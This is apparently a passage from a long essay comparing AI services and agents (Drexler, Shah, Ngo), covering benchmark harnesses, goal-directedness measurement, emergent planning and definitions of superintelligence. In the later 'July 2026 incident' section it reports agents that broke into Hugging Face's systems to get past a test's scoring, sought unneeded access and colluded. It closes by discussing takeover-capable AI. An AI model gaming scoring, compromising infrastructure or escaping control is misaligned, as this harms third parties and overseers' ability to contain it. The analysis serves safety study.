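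By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL, a public leaderboard where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one scaffold and 34 per cent in another. GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent in the same two scaffolds. Changing the scaffold changed each model's score by 34 points, while changing the model changed the score in each scaffold by 22.

These results can all be correct, because the effect of a component depends on which alternatives researchers compare. Three well-made programming scaffolds may perform about equally well, while a scaffold that deletes the model's reasoning can ruin its performance. Chance also affects the results of small experiments. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds, with only 15 tasks for each combination. The largest difference between scaffolds for one model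 was four tasks, and repeating a test could change the result by about two tasks.

The effects of the model and the harness are not always additive. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Kimi K3 in Anthropic's Claude Code scored about seven points lower than its average and the harness's average would predict. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites evidence that models trained on records from one harness can lose as much as 29 points in another. Replacing the algorithm behind a service could therefore lower performance because the new model was trained with a different interface, even if it is generally better at learning.

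### Dividing the work among several agents

Ngo and Shah had disagreed about how far people could divide complex tasks among services. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on this question in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five architectures on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. One architecture was a single agent. The other four divided the work among several agents, which worked separately, debated with each other, reported to a coordinator, or both debated and reported to a coordinator. All five architectures had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

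Dividing the work helped when parts of the task were independent. In financial analysis, adding a coordinator raised the average success rate from 0.349 to 0.631, because agents could examine news, company filings and operations at the same time. In PlanCraft, where agents make objects in the game Minecraft, each step depends on the previous one. The single agent's success rate there was 0.568, while the four divided systems had rates between 0.170 and 0.346. Some of their agents did needless work, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see. Across all benchmarks, the average effect of dividing the work was close to zero.

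Ngo was right that some tasks are hard to divide, but the financial results show that a divided system can also do better than a single agent. However, the agents in these teams were general language models rather than Drexler's specialised services, so the experiment does not directly compare CAIS with an AGI agent.

More capable models performed better in all five architectures. Kim and colleagues measured capability with an index that combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. In their statistical model, raising this index by one standard deviation added 0.126 to performance (95 per cent confidence interval 0.033 to 0.218), compared with an average of 0.430. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A simpler statistical model with only capability, the number of tools and the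 number of agents explained 36.0 per cent of the variation in new configurations, compared with 37.3 per cent for the full model.

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes systems with specialised components. In one design, a router sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. The paper's combined systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single large model's accuracy while reducing cost by up to 71 per cent. The paper also notes that two systems with identical structures can differ in accuracy, speed and cost if they contain different models.

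Kim and colleagues measured success, coordination and errors, while Gravara and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and cost. None of these is a measure of goal-directedness. A more capable model might succeed more often because it is more goal-directed, or because it has better knowledge and makes fewer mistakes.

### Separating goal-directedness from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these explanations apart. Their co-authors include Rohin Shah, from the 2019 exchange. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

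GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means that the system did as well as its abilities allowed, even if it did badly in absolute terms. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 18 cm by making full use of its measuring ability. If it actually reaches 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A more capable model could reach 19 cm but reaches only 17.5 cm, so it scores 2.5/4, or 0.625. The second model performs better but is less goal-directed. Similarly, the delivery firm's old and new route planners would both score 1 if each used all the ability it had, so the large rise in MEG after the swap would disappear.

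To estimate how well a model would perform if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For the tower task, they first gave the model noisy measurements of a single block and recorded its errors in estimating the block's height. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size for every block and chose the two that seemed tallest. Other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. They ran each of eight models 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

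Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the only task, but no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

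The models' rankings were similar across the four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Replacing only the model can therefore change how goal-directed a system is. Everitt and colleagues found no strong relation between goal-directedness and capability, which fits Maxwell's view that the two are independent. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

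Everitt and colleagues also varied the prompt, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt improved its performance and the second reduced it, but even with encouragement the model did not come close to using its full abilities. A company can therefore make a service somewhat more or less goal-directed by changing the prompt rather than the model.

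The experiment measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that neglected the tower because it had some other goal would get the same low score as a careless one. The method also assumes that a small task requires less persistence than a large one. All the tests used one simple world of blocks and models from 2025 or earlier. Everitt and colleagues left out most models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

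*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise warns that repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. In its tests, changes to the environment that left the task equally difficult did not disrupt a language model agent, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals did. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead consider how many simple objectives a system's behaviour would serve almost perfectly. They tested this approach only in toy environments.

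### Planning that training produces

Behaviour alone may not show whether a service has begun to plan internally. Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. They gave the network no planning component and no model of the game, yet it solved more levels when it had extra computing time before acting.

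Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined such a network using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes could detect where the network would later move and which way it would push the boxes. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different plan, the network's behaviour changed to match. These plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

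Chess provides similar evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual search procedure. In selected positions, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. However, Leela's network learns from the results of searches, so its training involved a planner, much as Self-AIXI's predictor learns from the choices of an agent. The Sokoban network is stronger evidence that planning can arise without a planner to imitate.

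The Sokoban network's inputs and outputs kept the same form throughout training, but it learned to plan internally. An AI service could also learn to plan, and an inspector who checked only its interface would miss the change. But Sokoban rewards planning, while translating a sentence mostly does not, and the plans researchers found were for solving the current level. Planning is a way of reaching an objective, so finding it does not imply that the network acquired a new objective or began planning beyond the game.

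A system can also build a planner outside the model. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. Nobody had supplied a planner for one maze game, so Astra wrote a route-finder, then added programs to handle fights and predict patrols' movements. A more capable model could therefore change how a service works if the service's interface already lets it run code.

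### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares two learning algorithms inside the same service while measuring goal-directedness separately from competence. Such a study could use the delivery firm's three services. Researchers would train each service twice, once with an ordinary algorithm and once with one that needs much less data, and keep the tasks, inputs, outputs, computing limits and objectives the same.

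The researchers would need to make two comparisons. In the first, they would train both versions to the same level of competence, checking each type of job separately because equal averages can hide different weaknesses. The version with the more efficient algorithm would have trained on less data, which might affect its behaviour. In the second, they would train both versions on the same data and use the method of Everitt and colleagues to adjust for the difference in ability. A difference in goal-directedness that appeared in both comparisons would be hard to attribute to competence or data alone.

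Each algorithm needs several training runs, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce different models. Suppose goal-directedness scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Detecting an average difference of 0.1 between two algorithms with 80 per cent reliability would take about 16 runs of each, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 63. That many runs would be expensive for a leading language model but feasible for small networks.

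The researchers should also look for goals that nobody assigned. They might offer the scheduler a choice that makes one parcel late today but prevents three late parcels tomorrow. If its objective covers only today, it should refuse. Accepting more often after the swap would suggest that the new algorithm has lengthened its planning horizon. Another test could offer extra computing power that would not improve today's schedule. Probes like those in the Sokoban study could reveal plans that do not affect the scheduler's choices in these tests.

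Each version should then run in several scaffolds, both frozen and with learning switched on. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in benchmark scores into the effects of the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and chance differences between repeated runs. The same calculation would work here, with goal-directedness in place of the benchmark score and the learning algorithm in place of the model. Maxwell's claim predicts little or no effect from the algorithm in frozen services. If the algorithm mattered only in scaffolds with memory and the freedom to act, the effect would appear in the interaction between algorithm and scaffold.

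A null result would be informative only if the researchers had decided in advance what difference would be too small to matter. It would also apply only to the algorithms they tested, and the one true learning algorithm might be far more efficient than any of those. A clear increase in goal-directedness at equal competence would be more decisive, because it would be a counterexample to the claim that changing the learner leaves a service's agency unchanged.

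## What deployed systems show

Nobody has run that experiment, but seven years of commercial products allow a rougher check on the predictions of Drexler, Shah and Ngo, who disagreed in 2019 about what companies would build.

### What each of them predicted

Drexler expected a collection of specialised services, and argued in an email exchange with Shah that sets of systems with well-focused skills would be the best way to achieve broad ability. He thought skills as different as organic synthesis and ancient Greek would have few direct links for a single integrated system to exploit.

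Shah expected developers to build specialised systems first, then integrated ones once they had enough data, computing power and model capacity. He conceded that a structured collection would work better in unfamiliar conditions.

Ngo predicted in his blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that unified agents would eventually overtake AI services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would optimise harder for self-improvement. He expected companies to merge services and take people out of the loop before that happened.

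These predictions overlap more than the debate suggests. Even Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. The sale of AI services therefore doesn't favour any of the three. The useful evidence is what systems the services run on and whether agents are replacing the services.

### Drexler's reassessment

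OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. When he reviewed the report in 2023, he judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

Drexler mainly revised his view of specialisation. Developers were now starting with a general model and fitting it to a focused role through further training or a prompt, and he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. His account still included services, but many of them no longer needed a separate system.

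Drexler was less comfortable about agents. Language models had shown that intelligence can emerge without goals, as Maxwell would have expected. But Drexler also noted that such a model can easily play the role of a system with goals, and in doing so become one. Depending on the prompt, it might pursue a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest. He now thought general agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed, though he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable than services.

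*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many parts of the 2019 report, perhaps including its core, but argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave the critic the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy, though the critic allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. Shah's summary also mentioned combining existing services, but even it did not quite anticipate that a new service might need only a new prompt.

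Drexler was assessing his own forecast before most agent products reached the market. The products of 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of it.

### One model behind many products

Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, compares 22 commercial products and research prototypes. Weber defines an AI agent minimally, as a component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. On this definition, an agent's identity depends above all on its system prompt, the standing instructions that define its behaviour. The model that processes the prompt is "in principle interchangeable".

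A language model by itself can only produce text. To use a tool, it writes a request, which the surrounding software carries out using its own credentials. A company can therefore give one model very different powers in different products. The delivery firm could use the same model without tools to translate messages, or give it access to the scheduling system to rearrange the day's deliveries. A single product can also use several models, as some chat products do, with a router that picks a model for each turn of the conversation.

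Weber's main forms differ in how much the model decides and how often a person can check its work:

| Form | What it does | When the user can check | Model calls per task | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | answers in a dialogue | after each answer | one | few |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | answers from passages that a search has already found | after each answer | one | none |
| Workflow | performs steps in a process designed in advance | at optional checkpoints | fixed by the process | fixed by the process |
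| Copilot | operates an existing application on request | after each action | two | functions of the application |
| Coding agent | plans and carries out programming work | at the end | open-ended | extensive |

A typical copilot has a router that identifies the user's request and a set of specialised workers that handle it. This is a small version of Drexler's collection of services. A coding agent instead plans, acts and checks the results in a loop until it determines that the task is complete. It therefore combines Dai's plan maker and plan executor. Weber finds that the coding agents of four major providers share one architecture.

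GitHub said it chose the name "Copilot" over "autopilot" because it did not intend anyone to run the generated code before a developer had reviewed it. The product later gained an agent mode with the same kind of loop as the other coding agents. This shows that a company can make a product more of an agent by changing who controls each step. But the models behind such products also changed over these years, so the new mode is not a clean case of agency increasing while the learner stayed the same.

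"Agent" is also a marketing term that vendors have an obvious reason to apply broadly, but Weber finds that the move from "copilot" to "agent" coincided with a real change in architecture. Copilots took single steps that the user could confirm, while products sold as agents carry out multi-step plans and show the user only the outcome. The label is therefore some evidence of how much control the user has, but not of whether a system pursues goals beyond its task. Weber was the only person to classify the systems, relied largely on vendors' own descriptions, and makes no claim about how common each form is.

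Some systems now create their own services. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent analyses a question, devises a strategy and delegates parts of the work to other agents that run in parallel. It then decides whether to create more agents. The lead agent is a modest version of the service-creating service in CAIS, and also of the overseer that worried Ngo, because it decides how to use all the other agents. So far, it has been possible to build such a system for a bounded job, answering a user's question.

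Weber's claim that models are interchangeable resembles Maxwell's claim that algorithms are, but supports it less than it seems to. Weber defines an agent mainly by its prompt, so replacing the model leaves the same agent almost by definition. The new model may still behave differently, and the scaffold experiments showed that a model can perform badly in an interface it was not trained for.

### How widely firms use agents

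*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. About 36 per cent of respondents worked for the larger organisations. If every response counts equally, roughly 28 per cent of respondents were scaling agents somewhere in their organisation. The share was much lower in any single part of the business: 12 per cent in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

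Drexler expected little practical demand for AGI agents. The survey shows growing demand for agents, but it counts whatever respondents call an agent, which could be an assistant that sorts support tickets or a system that runs a subsidiary. The low figures for each function suggest that firms are mostly giving agents particular jobs, which is closer to what Drexler described than to an AI running a company.

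Commercial selection limits what we can infer from deployed systems. Firms buy systems that do a specified job, and they have reason to withdraw one that starts doing something else. If general models sometimes acquired long-term goals, developers would try to train those goals away before release, and the worst cases might never become products. The scarcity of such goals among successful products is therefore weak evidence of how often training produces them. Selection can also make agency look like a consequence of better learning. Companies put their most capable models into agent products because weaker models fail at long tasks, so capability and agency would rise together even if neither caused the other.

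### How the predictions compare

Drexler was largely right about what AI products would do. Companies sell translation, coding and customer support as separate services, often with separate instructions and permissions. But he was largely wrong about what would be inside these products, since one general model can supply all of them. He argued that distant skills have little to do with each other. That may still be true of the connections inside a network, but developers have put the skills into one network anyway.

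Shah's predictions have been the most accurate of the three. Integrated models took over work that developers had expected to give to specialised ones, and the move from copilots to coding agents is a similar shift at the level of whole applications. However, he was considering one task at a time, and the models that succeeded were integrated across many tasks. They also adapt to new tasks more easily than his remark about unfamiliar conditions suggests. Modular design also persists, since coding agents still delegate work to subagents.

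Ngo was right that shared faculties would favour merging services, and that a merged system would be more useful if it could pick up new tasks without retraining. The change in when users check the work also fits his prediction that people would leave the loop. He gave no date for his larger prediction, that unified agents would overtake services, so it remains open.

Developers have turned the models behind their services into agents by adding tools, a loop and further training. This differs from the contest Ngo imagined in the comments under his post, in which companies applied supervised learning throughout the economy while separate research on agents eventually caught up. Services and agents now often share a model, so an advance in one can quickly improve the other. This fits Shah's prediction that people would use a general learner to build agents, although today's products are agents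 only in the weaker senses.

### The July 2026 incident

Maxwell had observed that classifiers kept improving without considering seizing other servers. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and investigators from the research nonprofit METR found that the attack was part of an effort to learn how to get past the test's scoring.

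The incident ended the trend that Maxwell hoped would continue, at least for systems that can act. It did not involve classifiers, so his original observation still holds. But the incident undermines the inference from classifiers to general systems with tools.

The incident also shows that a bounded task does not guarantee bounded behaviour. Each agent had a specific problem to solve and nothing to gain after the test. Shah had allowed for such an exception in *Reframing Superintelligence*, where seizing resources helps with the task before the time limit. Some of the agents had been working for days, which gave them enough time to seek extra access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many kept going because they believed the scoring included a check that OpenAI's version did not make. Their efforts gained them no points. The exception is therefore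 wider than Shah's wording implies, because a system may seek access it does not need if it expects the access to help.

Some agents stopped reasoning about their own problems and began collecting information and access that might be useful to the group. Drexler had predicted in 2023 that such subgoals could emerge across a whole system even if each part had a bounded goal. OpenAI meant these agents to work independently, but they shared information anyway. This counts against Drexler's more optimistic claim that communication between models is strictly optional, though the claim remains more plausible for the systems he was discussing, which only answer questions.

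None of this separates the effect of the learning algorithm from other causes. OpenAI gives several, starting with what training rewarded. During a training run that contributed to the model most responsible, attempts to find hidden files or probe the limits of the tools became more common, and training then reinforced them. This search for strange strategies apparently succeeded often enough to persist, although Drexler had expected optimisation to remove it. OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that judge how an agent completes a task as well as whether it succeeds, which is close to the penalty on side effects that Drexler recommended.

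The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed with each other during the attack. Agents with solvable problems had much less reason to look elsewhere.

Safeguards were also missing during the attack. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. This is the closest evidence in this case to a controlled comparison, and it measures the effect of the software and instructions around a model. OpenAI ran the test on its own models after the event, and "can fall" may describe the most favourable case. Even so, an effect of that size makes it hard to attribute the attack to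 a fixed property of the model.

The model did matter. One internal research model drove most of the activity, although OpenAI was testing several, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was comparable in scale. But, as with the benchmark results, models differ in more than their learning algorithms. Individual runs also differed, and some agents that learned of the attack refused to join it. There was no control group of agents with the same tools, tasks and access but a different learning algorithm.

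Mother Jones reports that METR's team relied heavily on Sol to search through the records, because doing so by hand would have taken too long. The same model had therefore taken part in the attack and helped to analyse it, with different instructions and different access. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any, so its good conduct as an analyst is weaker evidence than its misconduct during the test.

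Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR urged AI companies to log such cases and open the most serious to independent investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR wanted investigators to ask what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Investigators could rerun a test and change one condition at a time, whereas OpenAI changed the harness and prompt together. Changing the learning algorithm would be far more expensive because it would mean training another model.

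## Definitions of superintelligence compared

People define superintelligence in incompatible ways, so even a full explanation of the Hugging Face attack would not settle whether the agents behind it were superintelligent. Some definitions compare a system's performance with that of people, some compare how well it learns, and others depend on whether it could overpower humanity.

### Performing better than people

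In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His best-known argument depends on only one of those activities, designing machines. An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would lead to what he called an "intelligence explosion". A system that was superhuman at designing machines and poor at everything else might start the same process, but it would not meet his definition.

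Good's standard is higher than it may look, because the machine has to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. It must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. No human comes close to this. If abilities were unrelated, one person in a million would be in the top 1 per cent at three given tasks. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true proportion is higher, but even very gifted people are ordinary at most things. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system which only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

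Drexler treats Nick Bostrom's definition, from the book *Superintelligence* (2014), as the standard one. Bostrom requires that a system's intellectual ability "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all" the fields that matter. The word "virtually" allows for a few weaknesses, unlike Good's wording. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes Bostrom's explanation that the definition leaves open how the system is built and whether it is conscious. Bostrom also recognised "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly outperform people in one field and are useless outside it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, uses Bostrom's general definition.

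*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises Bostrom's account of several ways an intellect could be better than a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do things that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the others, so they differ mainly in what they can do at first.

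In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a threshold for superintelligence based on separate ratings of performance and generality. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the performance scale, a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can reach any of these levels in one narrow field or across many, but only a general system at the superhuman level counts as artificial superintelligence. A document on METR's website adopts the same threshold.

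The top level has no minimum margin, so a system could reach it by being slightly better than the best person at each task. Good and Bostrom require a large margin, but they don't say how large.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a formula. It sorts test tasks into families and compares an AI agent with a group of human experts on each family *F*:

*m*(*F*) = (*q*_A − *q*_H) / (*s* / √*n*).

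Here *q*_A and *q*_H are the average scores of the agent and the experts, *n* is the number of tasks in the family, and *s* is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference between their scores. The agent surpasses the experts in a family if *m* is at least some chosen value, such as 2. To reach AAI-5, the scale's highest level, the agent must surpass the experts in every family, keep improving itself, and score near the maximum on coordination and on the use of a body.

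The formula measures how certain we can be that the agent is better, not how much better it is. Suppose the agent leads by one point on average and *s* is 10. It fails with 100 tasks, where *m* is 1, but passes with 400 tasks and the same lead, because *m* is then 2. Testers who wanted to capture Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" would also have to set a minimum lead.

### Beating an entire field of experts

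Genewein and colleagues give a much more demanding definition. They use AGI for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With a group of 50,000, it would need to surpass 500,000 years of expert work within a year.

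The imaginary experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Genewein and colleagues include this condition because better tools make people more capable, which raises the standard. In the extreme case, people could build an ASI and have it solve the problem for them, so no system could ever outperform them. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build an ASI.

Comparing an ASI with groups of people also avoids having to decide what counts as one AI. A single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and it would be arbitrary to compare all of them with one person. Genewein and colleagues count the best result a group could achieve, even if it does so by leaving the work to its most talented member. The standard therefore varies by task. For writing a melody, it may be close to what the best living composer could do, and for designing a spacecraft,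 it is what a large organisation could do.

The speed condition is harder to apply. If the experts follow patients for ten years to see how they respond to a treatment, no system could make the same observations in one year. The condition makes sense only for work where most of the time is spent thinking.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They expected this to be a higher bar, perhaps much higher if people could use AI to extend their own abilities far into the superintelligent range. They set it aside because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to a system's thinking, they would still be needed to use it for results that people find worthwhile.

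Another problem with this alternative is that sheer numbers can satisfy it. If 50,000 people joined 100 million copies of a human-level system, they would enlarge the workforce by 0.05 per cent and probably change its results very little. The copies could pass even though none was better than a person. But a system that vastly outperformed people at almost everything would fail if it had one serious weakness that human helpers could make up for.

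### Learning better than people

Maxwell's definition covers any code that learns better and faster than the brain's algorithms while using fewer computational resources. It does not mention performance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position through a critique of AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a co-author.

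Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and we overlook what we cannot do because everyone else is equally bad at it. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

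The paper that proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) sorts definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them, and by scope, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. Good's definition is about doing anything intellectual that people can do, while Maxwell's is about learning and covers every domain. SAI is also about learning. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. The paper measures SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills, but leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

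Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions that cover every computable task, including Legg and Hutter's, because they think no system could meet them. One of their reasons is the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, whereas the Legg-Hutter score favours simpler environments. They also argue that a system with limited energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. This would follow if every task needed separate effort, but they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure.

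The best argument for defining superintelligence by how well a system learns is that learning is easier to measure. Testing whether a system can do everything requires an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas testers can measure learning by timing the system on unfamiliar tasks. But "speed" can refer to time, computation or experience. Suppose one system learns a game in two hours on 1,000 chips after playing 10,000 rounds, while another takes 20 hours on ten chips and needs only 500 rounds. The first is ten times as fast by the clock, but the second uses a tenth of the computation and a twentieth of the experience. Maxwell's definition requires an advantage in both speed and computation, so neither system clearly does better under it.

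A system's prior knowledge also affects how fast it learns. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Portuguese quickly without being an exceptional learner. François Chollet, the ARC Prize co-founder, accounted for this in the definition that Goldfeder and colleagues consider closest to their own. He measures how efficiently a system acquires skills relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the task. It is hard to say how much prior knowledge to allow for when a language model has been trained on much of the internet.

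SAI also does not have to be a single system. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, and they favour specialist systems that engineers combine where necessary. This is close to CAIS, where the ability to develop new services matters more than the range of any one service. Commercial products, however, have so far moved towards using one general model for many services.

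### Drexler's criticism of the standard definitions

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that the standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. He starts with Good's definition, which he reads as describing a highly competent adult, and sees Bostrom's as a continuation of it. In a 2018 talk of the same title, he said that such definitions amount to universal competence, which is different from being able to learn anything.

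Drexler was mainly concerned that people who assume a competent system must also be learning will expect it to keep changing and perhaps become unstable. He was also concerned that people who assume intelligence always includes both learning and competence will expect any system that can learn to have complicated internal states that nobody understands well. Either assumption makes AI seem harder to control than it needs to be, because developers can release a fixed system and do the learning elsewhere.

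This criticism of Good's and Bostrom's wording is only partly fair. Both define superintelligence by performance, and neither says that the system must learn while people use it. The confusion arises when readers infer how the system works from a definition of performance. Still, the wording does not make clear whether a system that had stopped learning would qualify. Learning a new subject is itself an intellectual activity, and Drexler says elsewhere in the report that the ability to learn is a capability like any other, so such a system might fail Good's definition for lack of that one ability. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's definition because it says "virtually all".

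### Shah's case against the learning definition

Shah objected to Maxwell's definition. He thought that AI services could become superhuman at nearly every task while people remained better at learning from few examples, and perhaps also used less power and computation. His reasons were that services can specialise far more than people do and pool what many copies have learned, and that developers can make models much larger than a human brain.

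An AI system that needs far more practice than a person to learn a job can still master it sooner if many copies pool their experience. Suppose a person needs 10,000 hours of practice, which takes nearly five years at 40 hours a week, and an AI system needs 100 times as much, or a million hours. If 1,000 copies of the system practise around the clock and combine their experience perfectly, they master the job in about six weeks. Developers can then copy the trained system onto any number of machines.

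Genewein and colleagues list similar advantages of digital systems. Identical copies of a network can exchange the changes that training makes to their parameters, along with records of their experiences. But Genewein and colleagues caution that another system's records may not be enough to learn decision-making from. For instance, a recording of a successful negotiation may not show which of the negotiator's choices mattered or what would have happened otherwise. Real copies would therefore need more than six weeks in some jobs.

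Shah's argument shows that a system can become superhuman without learning efficiently if there is enough experience to pool, but some tasks provide too little. If a new disease has affected only 30 people, a million copies of the system would still have only 30 medical records to study. They might do well by drawing on knowledge of other diseases, but that is itself a form of efficient learning. A political crisis with no close precedent presents the same difficulty. Learning efficiency therefore matters most for new tasks with little data, and Maxwell's definition includes this ability, which tests of familiar skills would miss.

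The objection is still enough to reject Maxwell's definition as an account of what most people mean by superintelligence. If a collection of services could outperform every human organisation at almost everything, it would be strange to deny that it was superintelligent merely because training it had used too much electricity.

### Overpowering humanity

An AI that outperforms people could still lose a conflict with them, so some AI safety writers define superintelligence, or a particular kind of it, by its power compared with humanity as a whole. One proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could outthink humanity strategically, because people had begun to call much weaker systems superintelligent. Some of those systems were excellent at certain coding tasks but still had trouble generalising. Others thought that the original word already had the stronger meaning and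 was worth defending.

A participant in the same discussion objected that whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as its intelligence. An AI that was not superintelligent might take over a poorly defended world, while a more intelligent one might fail against good security. Another participant pointed out that individuals have taken over large parts of the world even though they were cleverer than their rivals only in limited ways, and suggested the term "takeover-capable AI" instead. The writer replied that it was useful for the term to depend on defences, since people can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building such an AI or by making civilisation more robust.

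On this definition, a system can become superintelligent, or stop being so, without itself changing. If governments secured every laboratory and power station, an AI that could have overwhelmed them last year might no longer be able to. That would be odd for a scale of intelligence but is reasonable for a warning about danger, since the harm a flood does also depends on the height of a town's walls.

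The discussion also distinguished an AI that people could not control from one that could build an uncontrollable successor. A developer might keep the second, weaker kind in check by denying it the computers it would need to build the successor. This precaution would be much less useful against an AI that could already get around almost any restriction.

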